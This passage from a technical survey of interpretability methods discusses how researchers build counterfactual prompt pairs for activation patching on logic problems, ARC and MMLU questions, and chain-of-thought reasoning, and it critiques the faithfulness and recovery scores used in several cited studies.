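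A query edit changes both the fact and the rule that the model needs. A head that matters for the first word could therefore be handling either one. To study the rule separately, Hong and colleagues used the order in which the model writes its proof:

1. They first patched before the model had written anything, when its next token names a fact.
2. They then added the first sentence of the proof to each prompt, "A is true." to one and "D is true." to the other.
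3. They patched again, when the next token begins the rule.

The heads that find the rule and the heads that select the letter had strong effects at both stages, so the model appears to reuse them. Comparing the stages separates two moments in the proof but doesn't fully separate the fact from the rule, because the prompts at the later stage differ in the written fact as well as the query. The rules in this example also begin with the same letters as the facts, "A" and "D", so the model could be copying the letter. Problems in which B is true and A is false help test for this, because the proof begins with "B" but the rule still begins with "A".

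Hong and colleagues also made narrower edits to test what individual heads do:

| Edit | First letter of the proof | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Query changes from C to E | Changes from A to D | The whole path from the query to the fact |
| A becomes false and B becomes true | Changes from A to B | How the model chooses between facts |
| "Or" becomes "and" | Changes from A to B | How the model uses the logical operator |
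| The two rules swap places | Stays A | How the model finds the rule |

The edit to the facts has to change the truth values of both A and B. If only B changed, both would be true, and the proof could correctly begin with either. With "and", the proof begins with B because B is the false condition that leaves C undetermined.

Swapping the rules puts the wrong rule at each position without changing the answer. The researchers copied only the keys, the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. This should make a head that searches for a rule attend to the wrong one. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads they had already identified as finding the rule were the most affected.

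The two queries also differ in difficulty. Mistral-7B was correct on 96% of problems using the simple rule but only 70% of those using the "or" rule. A filter that requires correct answers to both prompts would therefore remove pairs mostly because of errors on the "or" rule.

### Changing a rule or fact behind a worked deduction

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies how models choose each step of a longer deduction. The problems contain 8 to 18 rules and facts, written with letters. The model lists the known facts, chooses one or two of them as premises, applies a numbered rule and adds the conclusion to the list. This fixed format avoids the difficulty of aligning freely written reasoning.

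The researchers first looked for tokens to which the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these were choices about which premise to use, whether to add a second premise or which rule to apply. They then created four types of pairs that change one of these choices:

| Edit | Choice that changes | Printed example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a fact that the deduction uses | Premise | The fact Q becomes K, so the next step starts from K |
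| Rewrite two rules | Whether to add a second premise | N first follows from V alone, then requires V and B |
| Replace the condition of a rule | Rule | "If O then U" becomes "If P then U", so the next step uses Rule 5 instead of Rule 2 |
| Change the search order in the solved examples | Premise | The next step starts from I instead of O |

The last edit does not change the rules or facts. In the printed example, both next steps are logically valid and the final answer stays the same. Researchers can therefore use the pair to trace the search strategy the model picked up from the solved examples.

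A program generated each pair and kept it only if the two prompts had the same structure. Nguyen and colleagues don't list the criteria for this check, but for changes to the search order they also required solved examples of equal length. Prompts with the same structure can still allow more than one correct next step. In the example where K replaces Q, V is also true and has a rule of its own, so the model could validly start from V. K is the expected choice only because of the search order in the solved examples.

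The researchers copied clean activations into the corrupted run, one attention head at a time, and measured the rise in the probability of the clean token. They patched at the changed facts or rules to find heads that read information, and at the token just before the choice to find heads that produce the choice.

In all four models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4), the reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. A few heads accounted for most of the effect on rule selection. In Llama, the strongest one raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points.

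Some of the heads credited with selecting a rule may be carrying information about the premise. In the printed example, the premise written just before the rule also changes, from O to M, and a model can use that premise to find a rule that uses M.

Nguyen and colleagues also switched off the heads while testing the models on two established logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Removing about 3% of the heads reduced Phi-4's accuracy to 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. The researchers attribute these scores mainly to guessing. The heads are therefore important on these benchmarks, but they may not carry the same information there as in the letter problems. Removing all of them also lowered MMLU scores more than removing the same share of random heads, so they aren't specific to deduction.

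### Why natural logic questions are harder to pair

None of these three studies patches activations on questions from a natural-language benchmark such as FOLIO. Hong and colleagues explain that the wording and meaning of existing benchmark questions vary too much for systematic edits. Letter problems avoid this variation and make it easy to see every rule that could lead to the answer.

Negation often adds a token. It can also leave the query undetermined when the researcher expects the answer to become "no", as in the example of the road that is not blocked.

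A model may also ignore an edited premise because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this on LogicBench, a benchmark that covers nine patterns of inference in everyday language. They negated a premise in each question, for example by stating that all men are immortal, and reversed the expected answer. Across seven models, average accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points.

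Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models failed to override their prior knowledge or had memorised the answers. But the edits also added a "not", and models may handle negation badly. Adding negations that agree with common sense would help separate these explanations.

Before building a pair, a researcher can ask the model the question without its premises. If it still gives the expected answer, the item is a poor choice for tracing how the model uses those premises. Replacing familiar words with invented ones reduces this problem.

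### When another rule gives the same answer

A question can also have more than one derivation. Here is an example with five premises:

1. If the road is blocked, the school is closed.
2. If the boiler is broken, the school is closed.
3. If the school is closed, Ana is still at home.
4. The road is blocked.
5. The boiler is broken.

The query is whether Ana is at home, and the answer is yes. One derivation uses premises 1, 3 and 4. If the researcher deletes premise 4, this derivation fails, but the answer is still yes because it also follows from premises 2, 3 and 5.

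A researcher who overlooked the boiler might expect the model to stop answering "yes" and, when it doesn't, wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact about the road. Deleting premises one at a time isn't a complete check either, because deleting premise 5 alone also leaves the correct answer unchanged. The answer becomes undetermined only when both facts are removed.

Both derivations use premise 3, so changing it affects both. If "not" replaces "still", the premise becomes "If the school is closed, Ana is not at home". The answer changes from "yes" to "no", and the prompts stay the same length if the model's tokeniser gives each word one token.

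A researcher can use this pair to trace how the model handles the third premise, but not to show whether the model relied on the road or the boiler. The model might also answer "no" just because the prompt contains the words "not at home". To test for this, the researcher can remove both facts from each prompt and allow "unknown" as an answer. A model that uses the premises correctly should then answer "unknown" to both prompts.

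To trace the fact about the road, the researcher has to remove the alternative derivation from both prompts, for example by changing premise 5 to "The boiler is new". Changing "The road is blocked" to "The road is open" in one prompt then makes its answer undetermined. The pair is usable if the prompts offer "unknown" as an answer and the model gives that answer for the changed prompt.

### Checking the new answer with a solver

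A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The researcher must first translate the question into logical form. Let R mean that the road is blocked, B that the boiler is broken, C that the school is closed and H that Ana is at home. With "→" for "implies" and "¬" for "not", the premises are R → C, B → C, C → H, R and B.

Hoppe and colleagues used a prover called Vampire, which works by refutation. It adds the negation of the query to the premises and looks for a contradiction. In the original example, it would add ¬H. It can derive C from R and R → C, and then H from C and C → H. This contradicts ¬H, so H follows from the premises.

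The researcher should run the prover twice for each prompt, once for the query and once for its negation. If neither follows, the answer is undetermined. If both follow, the premises contradict each other, and the researcher should discard the edit. For the example about Ana, the results are:

| Version | Does H follow? | Does ¬H follow? | Is Ana at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | Yes |
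| R deleted | Yes | No | Yes |
| R and B deleted | No | No | Undetermined |
| R and B both negated | No | No | Undetermined |
| C → H changed to C → ¬H | No | Yes | No |

Both checks matter even when an edit follows a fixed rule. Hoppe and colleagues wrote eight rules for negating premises in LogicBench. Four make the original conclusion false. For example, changing "if p then q" to "if p then not q" makes q false when p is true. The other four leave the original conclusion undetermined. One of these negates the premise of an argument like "Ana passed the test, so someone passed." If Ana didn't pass, someone else might have.

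Reversing the answer in that example is correct if "no" means that the conclusion doesn't follow, but not if it means that the conclusion is false, so the prompt has to specify which is meant. A prover would also catch what may be a misprint in one of the eight rules. The printed rule concludes "q" from "p or not q" and "not p", but the conclusion that follows is "not q".

The prover checks only the logical form, so a person still has to compare that form with the English text. In *A Implies B*, two of the printed sample problems pair a question about C with a proof about E. A prover given only the intended query, E, wouldn't detect the mismatch.

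Leaving the translation to a language model is risky for the same reason. Hoppe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate the questions into first-order logic for Vampire. After they negated the premises, Vampire could still parse 99% of the translations, but the share of correct answers fell from 84% to 64%. Most of the faulty translations were therefore well-formed logic that didn't match the question.

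## Multiple-choice questions that share no sentence pattern

Many questions in ARC and MMLU have neither numbers to edit, as word problems do, nor premises, as logic questions do. One ARC question asks what happens when two girls pull equally hard on opposite ends of a rope, and one MMLU question asks what is true of a type-Ia supernova. Each question has its own wording and tests its own piece of knowledge, so a researcher can't apply one editing rule to the whole dataset. "Replace the second number" works on every sum, but nothing in the rope question corresponds to the word "supernova". The answer key gives only a letter, with no expression or derivation from which to work out the answer to an edited question.

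The questions do share a layout. Each has a stem (the question itself) followed by a few options, usually labeled with letters. Because every question has this layout, it is the easiest part to edit.

### Changing the labels or the order

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes synthetic colour questions as well as ARC. The colour questions follow the pattern "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?" and offer four colours as options. Because the pattern never varies, the researchers could change the noun and the colour in any question. Changing the colour makes a different option correct, so this edit changes the content of the question, although the model only has to copy a word from the first sentence to answer. It may not even need the first sentence, since it could have learned in training that bananas are yellow. Wong and colleagues replaced the nouns with "this object"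 in their version for that reason.

For ARC, Mueller and colleagues kept only format edits, which change the presentation of the options and leave their content alone, because the prompts share no token-level template. Take a simplified question about why tigers have stripes:

| Version | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. To keep warm | B. To hide | C. To run faster | D. To find water | B |
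| Numbers as labels | 1. To keep warm | 2. To hide | 3. To run faster | 4. To find water | 2 |
| Random letters as labels | R. To keep warm | K. To hide | T. To run faster | M. To find water | K |
| New order | A. To find water | B. To keep warm | C. To run faster | D. To hide | D |

If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their answer labels, patching can locate where the model connects its answer, "To hide", to the label "B" or "K". It can't locate the scientific reasoning that led the model to choose "To hide", because every version requires the same fact about tigers.

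Changing the order of the options reveals a little more, because the correct option moves. Patching may then show where the model marks an option as correct, but still not how it determined which option is correct.

A researcher can separate an option's position from its label by changing both. Suppose a second prompt uses the random letters and lists "To hide" fourth, so the correct answer is "M". The researcher copies an activation from this prompt into the original one. The model should answer "M" if the activation holds the label, or "D", the fourth label in the original prompt, if it holds the position. "D" is correct in neither prompt, so it works like the answer of 18 in Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test. Mueller and colleagues found evidence that models identify the position of the right option before looking up its label.

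Wong and colleagues found the same sequence in Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained probes on ARC Easy questions to identify the winning option from activations at two places, the line break after the last option and the start of the answer. They then reassigned the letters without reordering the options. At the line break, middle-layer probes could still identify the winner's position but not its new letter. At the start of the answer, late-layer probes could identify the new letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to settle on an option as soon as they read the list, and to attach a label only when they are about to answer. Wong and colleagues report that their patching experiments also supported these two stages.

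### When the model can't use the new labels

Unfamiliar labels can make the question harder even though its content is the same. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy on ARC Easy with the usual letters and with random ones. The last column estimates how many pairs would survive a filter that requires both answers to be correct, assuming that errors on the two versions are independent:

| Model | Usual letters | Random letters | Both correct (estimate) |
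|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, so the small Qwen model does no better than chance with random letters. A correctness filter wouldn't solve this, because if the model guessed on every relabelled question, about 18% of pairs would still pass (0.73 × 0.25). That is almost the same as the estimate in the table, so nearly all the surviving pairs could be lucky guesses.

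Without a filter, the corrupted run may contain no definite answer, which changes what the contrast measures. Suppose the logit of "B" minus the logit of "K" is 4 on the original tiger question. If the model can use the new labels, the difference might be −4 on the corrupted prompt, and patching would trace the change from one label to another. If the model is guessing among R, K, T and M, the difference might be only −1. A patch that then restores "B" may have supplied the right label, but it may also have repaired the model's general ability to handle labels. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one can likewise break the behaviour without transferring another answer.

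These accuracies also make it risky to compare the models. Most pairs would contrast two usable answers for Llama, but an answer with a guess for Qwen. This alone could produce differences between the two patching maps.

### Adding a slot or editing the content by hand

Researchers can give all the questions a shared slot by adding text around them. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patches three models on 512 ARC Challenge questions whose prompts also state a score penalty. The experiments replace activations at the penalty number and at the response, in both directions. The paper selects layers using 128 separate questions, to avoid fitting the selection to the final results, and uses random changes of equal size as a control. This is a careful way to study how a stated penalty affects the model's choice, but the science questions are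 only the setting, so the experiments can't show which parts of the model answer them.

Studying the content requires changing the stem so that another option becomes correct. This is straightforward when a dataset comes with matching pairs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* takes its pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements with counterfactual versions. ARC and MMLU don't come with pairs, so someone has to write the second version of each question.

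The ARC question about the rope shows how much work this involves. The girls pull with the same force in opposite directions, and the correct option is that they stay where they are. Another option is that one girl pulls the other towards her, which should become correct if the forces are made unequal. This edit has to change both mentions of "the same force" in the stem. If only the first changes, the final sentence still asks what happens when the girls "continue to pull with the same force", which could mean the same as each other or the same as before.

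An expert also needs to approve the new answer. Two people pulling on a light rope always exert nearly equal forces on it, and the winner is usually the one with the better grip on the ground. A physicist might therefore reject the edited premise, even if the intended answer is obvious to a schoolchild. All this work produces only one pair, and the edit can't be reused on the question about the supernova.

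### Replacing the whole question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) replace every stem with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged, so they don't have to write a separate edit for each item. They want to find a circuit that explains how a model answered one particular question, rather than a circuit for a general ability.

Wu and Barez criticise MIB's label edits because the resulting circuits mainly contain connections that match labels. Replacing the stem is meant to find the connections through which the stem interacts with the options. This does change the scientific content, but it removes far more than one fact. For the supernova question, the corrupted prompt no longer gives the topic, the type of supernova or the instruction to find a true statement. A patch that restores the answer could be carrying any of these. The circuit probably still includes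 some label binding, because the model has to output its new answer as a letter.

The generic question also has a fixed length, while the original stems vary, so the prompts usually don't align token by token.

The model can still infer something about the question from the options after the stem is removed. The four options for the supernova question mention binary systems, young galaxies, gamma-ray bursts and X-rays, which makes the topic fairly clear. Other options come close to revealing the answer. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which tries to pack a question into a single inserted vector, also shows the model ARC Easy options without the question. Its example lists a wooden spoon, an iron nail, a plastic cup and a glass bottle. A reader can guess that the question is about materials, and the nail stands out as the only metal object.

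Patching can't find the components behind a preference that both runs share, such as one for the nail, the first option or the longest option. The experiment measures what the stem adds to these preferences. The experiment has no second correct answer, so Wu and Barez compare the logit of the correct option with the average logit of the three wrong ones.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

The usual faithfulness score for a circuit has the same form as the recovery score:

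usual score = (L_circuit − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

L measures how strongly the output favours the correct option. L_clean and L_corrupted are the values of L when the full model runs on the clean and corrupted prompts. L_circuit is the value when the circuit runs on the clean prompt and the rest of the model uses activations from the corrupted prompt.

Wu and Barez show how this score can fail with three questions from MMLU's marketing section, which they gave to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In these examples, L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones:

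| Question | L_clean | L_corrupted | L_circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The model gets question 1 wrong, giving the correct option less probability than the average wrong one. Replacing the stem lowers L by only 0.12. The circuit's L is 0.26 above the corrupted run's, and dividing by 0.12 gives a score above 2. The circuit does better than the model on this question but doesn't reproduce the model's behavior.

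On question 2, the model favours the correct option more strongly without the question stem. When probabilities are normalised over the four options, the correct one gets about 54% without the stem and 38% with it, so the gap in the formula is negative. The circuit's value is even lower, so the score divides one negative number by another and comes to 1.32. A reader who saw only this score might think the circuit had outperformed the model.

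On question 3, the stem helps, but the model already gives the correct option a probability of about 65% without it. Wu and Barez suggest that a preference for certain answer positions can cause this. The circuit does much worse than the model does on the corrupted prompt, so the circuit's score is far below 0.

Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably fix the problem. On the 152 MMLU astronomy questions, the average score still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew, while on IOI sentences it mostly stayed between 0 and 1. The IOI corruption reliably removes the information the model uses to choose the correct name, whereas replacing a question's stem may make the correct answer more likely, less likely or about as likely as before.

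Wu and Barez therefore use a bounded score, which they call normalized deviation faithfulness:

bounded score = 1 − min(|L_clean − L_circuit| / |L_clean − L_corrupted|, 1)

The score compares the circuit's distance from the full model with the gap between the two prompts. For question 2, the circuit differs from the model by 0.17 − 0.09 = 0.08, and the gap is 0.39 − 0.17 = 0.22. The ratio is 0.36, so the score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Wu and Barez report 0.68, and rounding in the printed values can account for the difference.

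This score suits their goal better, because a circuit that improves on the model's answer no longer gets credit for doing so. But the bounding hides several things:

- **The direction of the error.** Usual scores of 0.68 and 1.32 both become 0.68.
- **The size of large errors.** The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score 0, although one favours the correct option more than the model does and the other has lost the model's strong preference for it.
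- **A reversed contrast.** Nothing in the 0.68 for question 2 reveals that the stem made the model's answer worse.
- **An unstable denominator.** On question 1, a change of only 0.12 in the circuit's output can move the score from 1 to 0, and the score is undefined if the two prompts give the same value.

The bounds also affect averages. If one circuit has a usual score of 1 and another has −1, the usual scores average 0, but the bounded scores average 0.5. This is one reason a poor circuit can have a positive average.

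*Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves its recovery scores unbounded and confirms that no gap is smaller than 0.000001. This check prevents division by a gap near zero, but question 1 would easily pass it. It is more informative to report the raw values for both prompts alongside either score, and to count the questions on which the corrupted prompt did better.

### What 1.3% of the connections recover

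The main result is that a circuit with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections, or 1.3%, gets an average bounded score of about 0.6 on MMLU. For the main experiments, Wu and Barez measured L with logits instead of probabilities. They found each circuit as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote nine paraphrases of the question's stem.
2. A gradient method estimated the importance of every connection for the original question and for each paraphrase, which gave ten rankings.
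3. The researchers took the 5,000 highest-scoring connections from each ranking to form ten circuits.
4. They ran all ten on the original question and kept the one with the highest bounded score.

Reaching the same score with only the original question's ranking took about 200,000 connections, or 51.7% of the total. Averaging the ten rankings into one didn't help.

Wu and Barez chose the best of ten circuits by the same score they report, which favours high results. To check how much luck could contribute, they also chose the best of ten random circuits for each astronomy question. These scored near 0.2 until they contained more than 50,000 connections, so selection alone doesn't explain the 0.6. But random circuits, and the connections left over after removing the chosen circuit, typically score 0.1–0.2 rather than 0, so the result is closer to that of a useless circuit than it first appears.

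The chosen circuit also may not be the only one that would work. Wu and Barez compared the IOI circuits from different versions of a sentence and found that two circuits shared, on average, only about 30% of their combined connections. In a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 connections had an average score of 0.4 on the astronomy questions. Those circuits contained 0.3% of the model's connections, so the lower score doesn't show that larger models need a greater share.

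Wu and Barez describe the main result as recovering about 60% of the model's performance. The averages behind this figure include questions the model gets wrong, and a circuit scores well on those if it favours the correct option as little as the model does. The circuits therefore don't necessarily answer 60% of the questions correctly, or 60% as many as the full model does.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits the claim further. The other 98.7% of the connections still carry activations from a prompt with the same options, labels and layout, which can represent what each option means, which one sounds plausible and which letters are available. The 1.3% therefore has to carry much of the difference that the stem makes, but it doesn't have to answer the question on its own. The ARC circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested were similar in size, but they came from MIB's label edits, so they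 don't necessarily perform the same function.

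## Pairs that include the model's written-out reasoning

Most natural word problems are too hard for a model to answer in a single pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested two models on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% correctly when told to give only the final number and 84.6% when told to reason step by step. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 19.8% and 89.2% correctly under the same two instructions. A researcher who keeps only the questions the model answers correctly would therefore start with about 115 for Llama without written reasoning, or about 1,100 with it.

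Once the model writes out its reasoning, that text becomes part of the input for its final answer. The researcher chooses the edit to the question but not the text the model writes in response.

### What one changed number does to the reasoning

Take the two-step problem "Mia buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 5. How many pens does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. Changing 6 to 9 makes the answer 31, and the two questions align token by token. But the model may then write quite different solutions, as in this invented example:

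| Part | With packs of 6 | With packs of 9 | Do the positions align? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | … 4 packs of 6 pens … | … 4 packs of 9 pens … | Yes |
| Opening | (none) | Let's find the total first. | No |
| First step | 4 packs of 6 pens is 24 pens. | 4 × 9 = 36. | Only 24 with 36, by role |
| Second step | She gives away 5, so 24 − 5 = 19. | After giving away 5 pens, Mia has 36 − 5 = 31 pens left. | Only the two subtractions, by role |
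| Ending | The answer is | The answer is | Yes, counting from the end |

A researcher could match 24 with 36 by hand or with a span schema. But the vectors at those positions also depend on the different words before them, so a patch may transfer some of the wording along with the value. Sometimes the number 24 never appears, so there is nothing to match. For example, a model could compute that giving away 5 pens leaves 1 in an opened pack, and add it to the three full packs.

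The endings of the two prompts align well but reveal little about the calculation, because by the time the model reaches "The answer is", it has already written 19 or 31 and only has to copy it. A patch at the earlier "19" can change the final answer without affecting any calculation. To study the subtraction, the researcher can end the prompts just after "24 − 5 =" and "36 − 5 =" and compare the logits for 19 and 31.

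Even at that point, the written total can hide the effect of the edited fact. If the researcher restores the clean activation at the number of pens per pack, the corrupted text still contains 36, and the model can subtract from that total. Qu and Gomes avoided this by patching the question and then letting the model write its reasoning, so the patch could influence the text too.

### What three studies hold fixed

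Three studies that patch activations from written reasoning differ in what they change between the two runs:

| | *From Reasoning to Answer* | Dura and colleagues | Mehrafarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One condition changes | Same | Same |
| What produces the contrast | The changed condition | A solved example with or without reasoning | An instruction to reason or to give only the answer |
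| Models | Three distilled DeepSeek R1 models | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Sample | 22 to 67 pairs per model | 32 SVAMP problems | 1,319 GSM8K questions |
| Alignment | Standard endings and padding | The position after "The answer is" | Every patch goes to the last token of the prompt |
| Score | Recovery score | Similarity to the reasoning run, and recovery of the correct answer's lead | Whether the patched run reaches the correct answer |

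Only the study in the first column changes a fact in the question and compares the model's answers with and without the change. In the other two studies, the same answer is correct in both runs, so patching can't trace how the model uses any particular fact. These studies test what the written reasoning contributes. They also need different scores, because the usual one is the logit difference between the two runs' correct answers.

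### Changing the question and patching the ending

*From Reasoning to Answer* studies three models that are smaller than DeepSeek R1 and were trained to reproduce its reasoning. They write a long reasoning text before each answer. OpenAI's o1 generated 200 pairs of questions for the experiment. In one pair, the first question is whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the second is the same question about a hexagon. In 103 pairs, both answers were single tokens for all three models.

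Each model then reasoned about both versions, and the researchers discarded responses longer than 3,000 tokens. That left 59 pairs for the distilled Llama model (8 billion parameters), 67 for the larger Qwen model (7 billion), and only 22 for the smaller one (1.5 billion), which tended to write the longest responses. The researchers describe no filter that checks whether the model answered correctly.

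The researchers replaced the end of each reasoning text with a standard phrase stating its conclusion, and standardised the end of the final response in the same way. They padded the rest as described earlier, but patched only the standard phrase and the last few tokens before the final answer, so the patching analysis left out most of the reasoning.

Patching the one token that differed between the standard phrases gave a recovery score of up to about 0.5. This effect faded in the middle layers, at about the same layers where patching the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that information moves from the reasoning to the answer in those layers. The pattern appeared across the pairs and with two different standard phrases.

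The main objection is that the patched token contains the answer. The experiment can show that the final response depends on the conclusion written in the reasoning, but not how the model used the word "pentagon" to reach that conclusion. The effect was larger when the reasoning and the final response both put the answer in the same LaTeX box command. The researchers suggest that this may be due to attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Such heads would copy the number that followed the command earlier.

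The paper also describes the patch as highly effective at flipping the answer, but a score of about 0.5 can mean only that the model no longer prefers either answer. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of patching too. According to the set-up, the researchers copied corrupted activations into the clean run, but the results and the formula describe the opposite direction. Since the two directions test different things, a reader would need to check the code before comparing this result with others.

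### Showing worked reasoning or a direct answer

Dura and colleagues kept the question and changed the solved example before it, because editing numbers or operations might interfere with the reasoning process. Both examples end with "The answer is", so the model tends to use that phrase too, which let the researchers find the position where it produces its answer.

This gave the researchers one position to patch in the direct-answer run but many possible sources in the reasoning run. They copied the output of each attention head at each reasoning token to the position after "The answer is". Individual heads had little effect, so the researchers grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched those heads together.

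They measured how far the resulting probabilities were from those of the reasoning run, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. With their formula, this is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. Patching reduced the average from 0.387 to 0.242. They also measured the correct answer's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token:

margin recovery = (M_patched − M_direct) / (M_reasoning − M_direct)

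The average was 0.178, so patching restored less than a fifth of the margin that reasoning added.

The most serious objection comes from one of their own controls. When they took the activations from the reasoning for a different, randomly chosen problem, the divergence still fell to 0.259, a drop 88% as large as the original one, even though the source text contained the wrong names and numbers. Most of the shift in probabilities may therefore reflect something general, such as readiness to give a number in the expected format, rather than the solution to the problem.

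The researchers chose the heads separately for each question using the same score they report, but this selection doesn't seem to explain the result, because repeating it with random activations did not produce the same improvement. Switching off the heads selected by divergence reduced accuracy with reasoning from 65.6% to zero, compared with 37.5% when the same number of random heads were switched off. But accuracy on bare sums also fell, from 34.4% to 9.4%, so these heads are not specific to written reasoning.

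The reasoning run isn't always a good reference either, because it got 11 of the 32 problems wrong (65.6% accuracy). On those problems, making the direct run more like the reasoning run doesn't bring it closer to a solution. The scores also cover only the first token of the answer, which is a single digit in Qwen 2.5.

### Copying a reasoning state into a direct-answer run

Mehrafarin and colleagues copied the residual stream from one reasoning token to the last token of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and then had the model generate up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every reasoning token, at every second layer and the final layer, and counted a patch as successful if the last number in the output was correct.

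At least one patch succeeded on 99.5% of the questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. These figures include questions the model had answered incorrectly in the original reasoning run. The researchers conclude that the hidden states often contain enough information to solve the problem even when the written solution fails.

This percentage depends heavily on the number of attempts. Testing 16 layers on a 150-token solution gives 2,400 patches for one question, and only one of them has to work. The success rate for individual patches was much lower, at 18–33% in Llama depending on the layer.

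A further difficulty is that the patch may simply make the model start reasoning. The direct-answer prompt tells it not to show any steps, but many patched runs wrote them anyway. The results for Llama differ sharply by type of output:

| Output after the patch | Share of patches that led to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| Brief reasoning | 36.6% |
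| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

The last figure is close to Llama's 8.7% accuracy without a patch. If the copied states usually contained the answer, the model should have given it immediately much more often.

The most effective source tokens also fit this explanation. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time in Llama, compared with 19.2% for the results of calculations and 13.2% for the numbers used in them. Tokens in the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than later ones, although the model had usually not reached the answer by then. When the model could write enough text, patching at a single early location and layer recovered up to 80% of the questions.

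A patched run that writes its own solution is effectively a second attempt at the problem. Llama solves most GSM8K questions when it reasons, so it isn't surprising that at least one of thousands of attempts succeeds where the original failed. In one example, the original reasoning miscalculated the number of seconds in four hours, and the patched run redid the calculation correctly. This doesn't show that the copied state already contained the correct result.

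The researchers tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions, they replaced the copied states with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the correct answer, so the content of the state matters. But that content could be an instruction to reason rather than information about the problem.

Copying states from the reasoning for another question, as Dura and colleagues did, would help separate these possibilities, as would limiting the output length. When Mehrafarin and colleagues limited the output to fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter of the reasoning became the best source, as expected if that quarter contains the answer. They searched at least 50 combinations of position and layer to get this result.

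### Writing the reasoning by hand

A researcher who wants a counterfactual about one value can write the reasoning for both prompts. In Mia's problem, the text could stop just before the answer:

| Version | Question | Written reasoning | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Packs of 6 | 4 × 6 = 24. After giving away 5, she has | 19 |
| Consistent edit | Packs of 9 | 4 × 9 = 36. After giving away 5, she has | 31 |
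| Changed intermediate value | Packs of 6 | 4 × 6 = 36. After giving away 5, she has | 31 or 19 |

All positions now align, and the final answer doesn't appear in the text. The consistent edit changes the pack size in the question, its copy in the first step and the total. The last version changes only the total, so it can test whether the model relies on the written value. The model should answer 31 if it does and 19 if it works from the question instead. However, this version puts a false statement in the prompt, and an unexpected answer could mean that the model recalculated the total or that the error disrupted its reasoning.

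*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a test of this kind without patching. The researchers replaced one intermediate result with a random number and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly. It often did, both in multiplication and in dynamic programming, where a solution builds on stored results. The success rate was considerably lower for multiplication, so a written value determines the answer more reliably in some tasks than in others.

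Patching can also show where the model reads the value. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three solved examples gave the models a fixed format for the steps, so token positions matched across problems of the same type. The models followed the format and solved the problems almost perfectly.

They first trained probes to identify the values from the activations. On problems of this form in Qwen2.5 7B, a probe identified the final answer with at most 17.9% accuracy before the reasoning began and 100% during it. For the intermediate value B, the figures were 50.5% and 100%. They then intervened on the activations. Once the reasoning was complete, changing its representations could change the final answer, but changing the original problem's representations could not. Each step depended mainly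 on the one before it.

This supports the concern about Mia's problem, where the written 36 can hide the effect of restoring the pack size. But Kudo and colleagues use problems with only single-digit values, and they chose artificial problems partly because natural-language datasets are difficult to control in this way. A model that has learned a strict format from three examples may also rely on its written steps more than it would when free to choose its own format.

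Researchers can also prescribe the format but let the model write the steps, as Nguyen and colleagues did with deduction. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of two to six facts about invented names, such as "The r of X is Y". The model writes each intermediate name on a numbered line and then gives its answer.

For each step, the researchers changed the one fact that determines its result. They included enough other facts for the changed chain to reach a new answer, and a program confirmed the answers for all 1,000 changes. In one intervention, they copied the activations of the changed name into the model's run on the original prompt, and counted a success only if the model gave the answer that the change implied. This method keeps the counterfactual to one fact, but the facts come from a template, and natural questions rarely provide a complete alternative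 chain.

### When the text is not the model's own

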